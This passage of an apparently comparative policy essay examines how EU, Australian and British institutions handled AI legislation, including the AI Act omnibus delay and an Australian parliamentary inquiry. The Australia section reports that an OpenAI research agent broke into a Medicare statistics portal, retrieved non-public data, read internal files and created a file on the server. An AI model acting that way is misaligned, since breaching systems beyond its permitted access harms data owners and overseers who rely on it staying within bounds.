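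Parliament's committees resisted the decision. Axel Voss, who led the legal affairs committee's work on the directive and belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty. A week later the committee on the internal market and consumer protection voted to keep working on liability rules, although the member preparing its opinion had called the directive premature and unnecessary.

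Their protest had no legal effect. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal later that year, leaving Parliament and the Council with nothing to adopt. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal before the other institutions have acted on it, if it can justify doing so. Voss could only ask the Commission to reconsider, whereas a member of Congress can reintroduce a bill that a chair has shelved.

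In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, saying that companies needed simpler rules and more time. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the act's main duties on high-risk systems would have applied, and delayed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The original deadline gave the Commission an advantage over opponents of the delay, because rejecting the whole package would have left companies facing duties for which the technical standards were not ready.

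The final law bans AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, a ban that legislators added to the Commission's proposal. Users of the chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images the previous winter, and this is a more likely reason for the addition than anything a commissioner said.

The delayed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Although the Commission had gone from talking about extinction to talking about red tape, its proposal left in place the core duties on models with systemic risk, the part of the act that deals with catastrophic risk.

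### Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September, which makes it possible to compare the government's position before and after his announcement.

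In April, the Australian Government (2026) replied to a Senate committee's November 2024 report on AI. The reply compared AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that can reshape productivity and public services. Albanese's national framework in July was about copyright, education, the workforce and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). Both are mild cases of putting other aims first, and neither amounts to a claim that catastrophic risk is small.

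But the government had already promised binding rules of some kind. *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing from August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), reports that the government planned mandatory standards for AI and expected to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

| | Before the disclosure | After it (10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Copyright, education, workforce, energy | Security and safety of frontier models |
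| Binding rules | Mandatory standards, with no statement of who must follow them | Developers must report incidents quickly and allow independent checks |
| Enforcement | An Office of AI to coordinate policy | A safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and possible new criminal offences |
| Bill expected | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |

The disclosure therefore seems to have changed what the government wanted in the law but not when it planned to introduce it. AWP's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, a Swiss news agency report, gives early 2027 as the expected date after the November announcement. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that ministers would add the regulator to bills they were already writing.

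Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, and that there might be more serious ones elsewhere (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The new rules would also apply to more dangerous failures, but he defended them as a response to a hack, not as protection against extinction.

#### The hearing of 6 October

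The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Labor MP Jo Briskey, held the hearing at which OpenAI apologised. Both houses had set up the committee on 20 August. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI first emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, and the prime minister's office found out nine days later. So the breach can't be the reason the houses set up the committee.

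The opposition had proposed the joint select committee. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's support for what they called the opposition's initiative, and said that AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges". An audit committee chaired by Linda Burney had earlier recommended a permanent joint committee on AI (GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use*). The hack of Hugging Face had been public for a month when the houses voted, and may have made the government more willing to agree.

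The breach did affect who testified, and it became the most urgent subject of the committee's general inquiry. Days after Albanese's disclosure, the committee called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it, and said the company would welcome mandatory reporting (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The hearings lasted all week, and artists' representatives also gave evidence on copyright, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

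Albanese's disclosure is the clearest example in these three cases of an executive statement changing a committee's work within days. It had this effect because it gave legislators a fact they didn't have, and his opinion of AI risk had little to do with it. The breach would probably have become public anyway. Emails and texts that a minister later tabled at a senator's request show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

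The committee may then have influenced the executive. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), it sent its early recommendations to Albanese on 12 October, and the government said its November measures aligned with them. But the government had also commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies and accepted all of the review's 18 recommendations. A minister who already intends to act has good reason to credit a committee that includes the opposition, since the bill will need votes in a Senate where Labor has no majority.

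The committee's final report has 46 recommendations, some more demanding than the government's plans. The committee wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside frontier developers, and it wants a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Binding rules on access would need legislation, so they depend on what the government puts in its bill, though the Senate can amend it. The two houses could set up the standing committee by resolution, as they did the current one.

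Albanese didn't need to do much to persuade voters when he announced tougher rules, because the public was already wary of AI. In a JWS Research survey in August, before the disclosure, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Institutions and events

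| Check | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were legislators already moving? | Yes. A Commons committee asked for a bill before Sunak's warning | Yes on general-purpose models; the Commission began the Omnibus | Yes. The committee existed before ministers knew of the breach |
| What reasons did they give? | Escaped AI agents, gaps in the law, weak redress | Pause letter (2023); legal uncertainty (2025) | Moral, strategic and economic challenges, then the breach |
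| Did the leader's party dissent? | Labour MPs chair both committees that want a bill | Voss opposed the withdrawal | Little open conflict over safety; Briskey's committee and the government largely agree |
| What happened without the statement? | Labour produced no frontier bill before Burnham's warning either | Parliament had voted for duties on developers before von der Leyen spoke | A bill was due in early 2027 before the disclosure |

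The check on dissent is weaker in Britain than in the United States. When Paul or Hawley defies a president, he may stop a bill or risk a primary challenge. A Labour MP who signs a select committee report calling for a law does not vote against the government, and MPs elect most committee chairs by secret ballot, so party leaders can't easily punish a chair for her recommendations. British committees can therefore disagree with a prime minister openly and often with little risk to their members, partly because their reports don't oblige the government to act.

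Institutions explain much of what happened to the proposals. Sobel's bill had little chance without government support, and Voss could not save a directive that the Commission wanted to withdraw. The executive did not need to persuade anyone in either case. An American committee chair can block a bill that the president wants, while a British chair can embarrass ministers but has no bill to block. The executive, rather than the committee, controls which new laws advance in these systems, so its decisions predict what will pass much better than its descriptions of the danger do.

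Government control of the agenda and committee pressure can't explain why Britain and Australia differ, because both countries have centre-left governments that largely control what the lower house debates, and committees that want binding rules on frontier developers. Britain's leaders gave far graver warnings, but in December 2026 Australia was drafting a law that provided for a regulator and Britain was not. One difference is that an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system and its developer had stayed silent for weeks. Another is that Albanese had promised legislation. He did so before he heard about the breach, so the breach explains the bill's safety provisions better than it explains why there is a bill.

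Britain may also have more to lose than Australia by legislating. Its institute tests American models by agreement with their developers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting access. A minister who feared losing access again would have a reason to delay a law even while believing the danger was serious. Australia also has a safety institute, but Britain's has been central to the country's claim to lead on AI safety.

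Britain has since had its own incident. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers, and people misusing AI tools pose a different problem from an agent that acts on its own. But if incidents inside a country's own government lead it to turn warnings into bills, British ministers should be more willing to regulate frontier developers in the next session than they were in 2024. If they still propose only cyber security measures, the Australian breach probably mattered less than Albanese's earlier decision to legislate.
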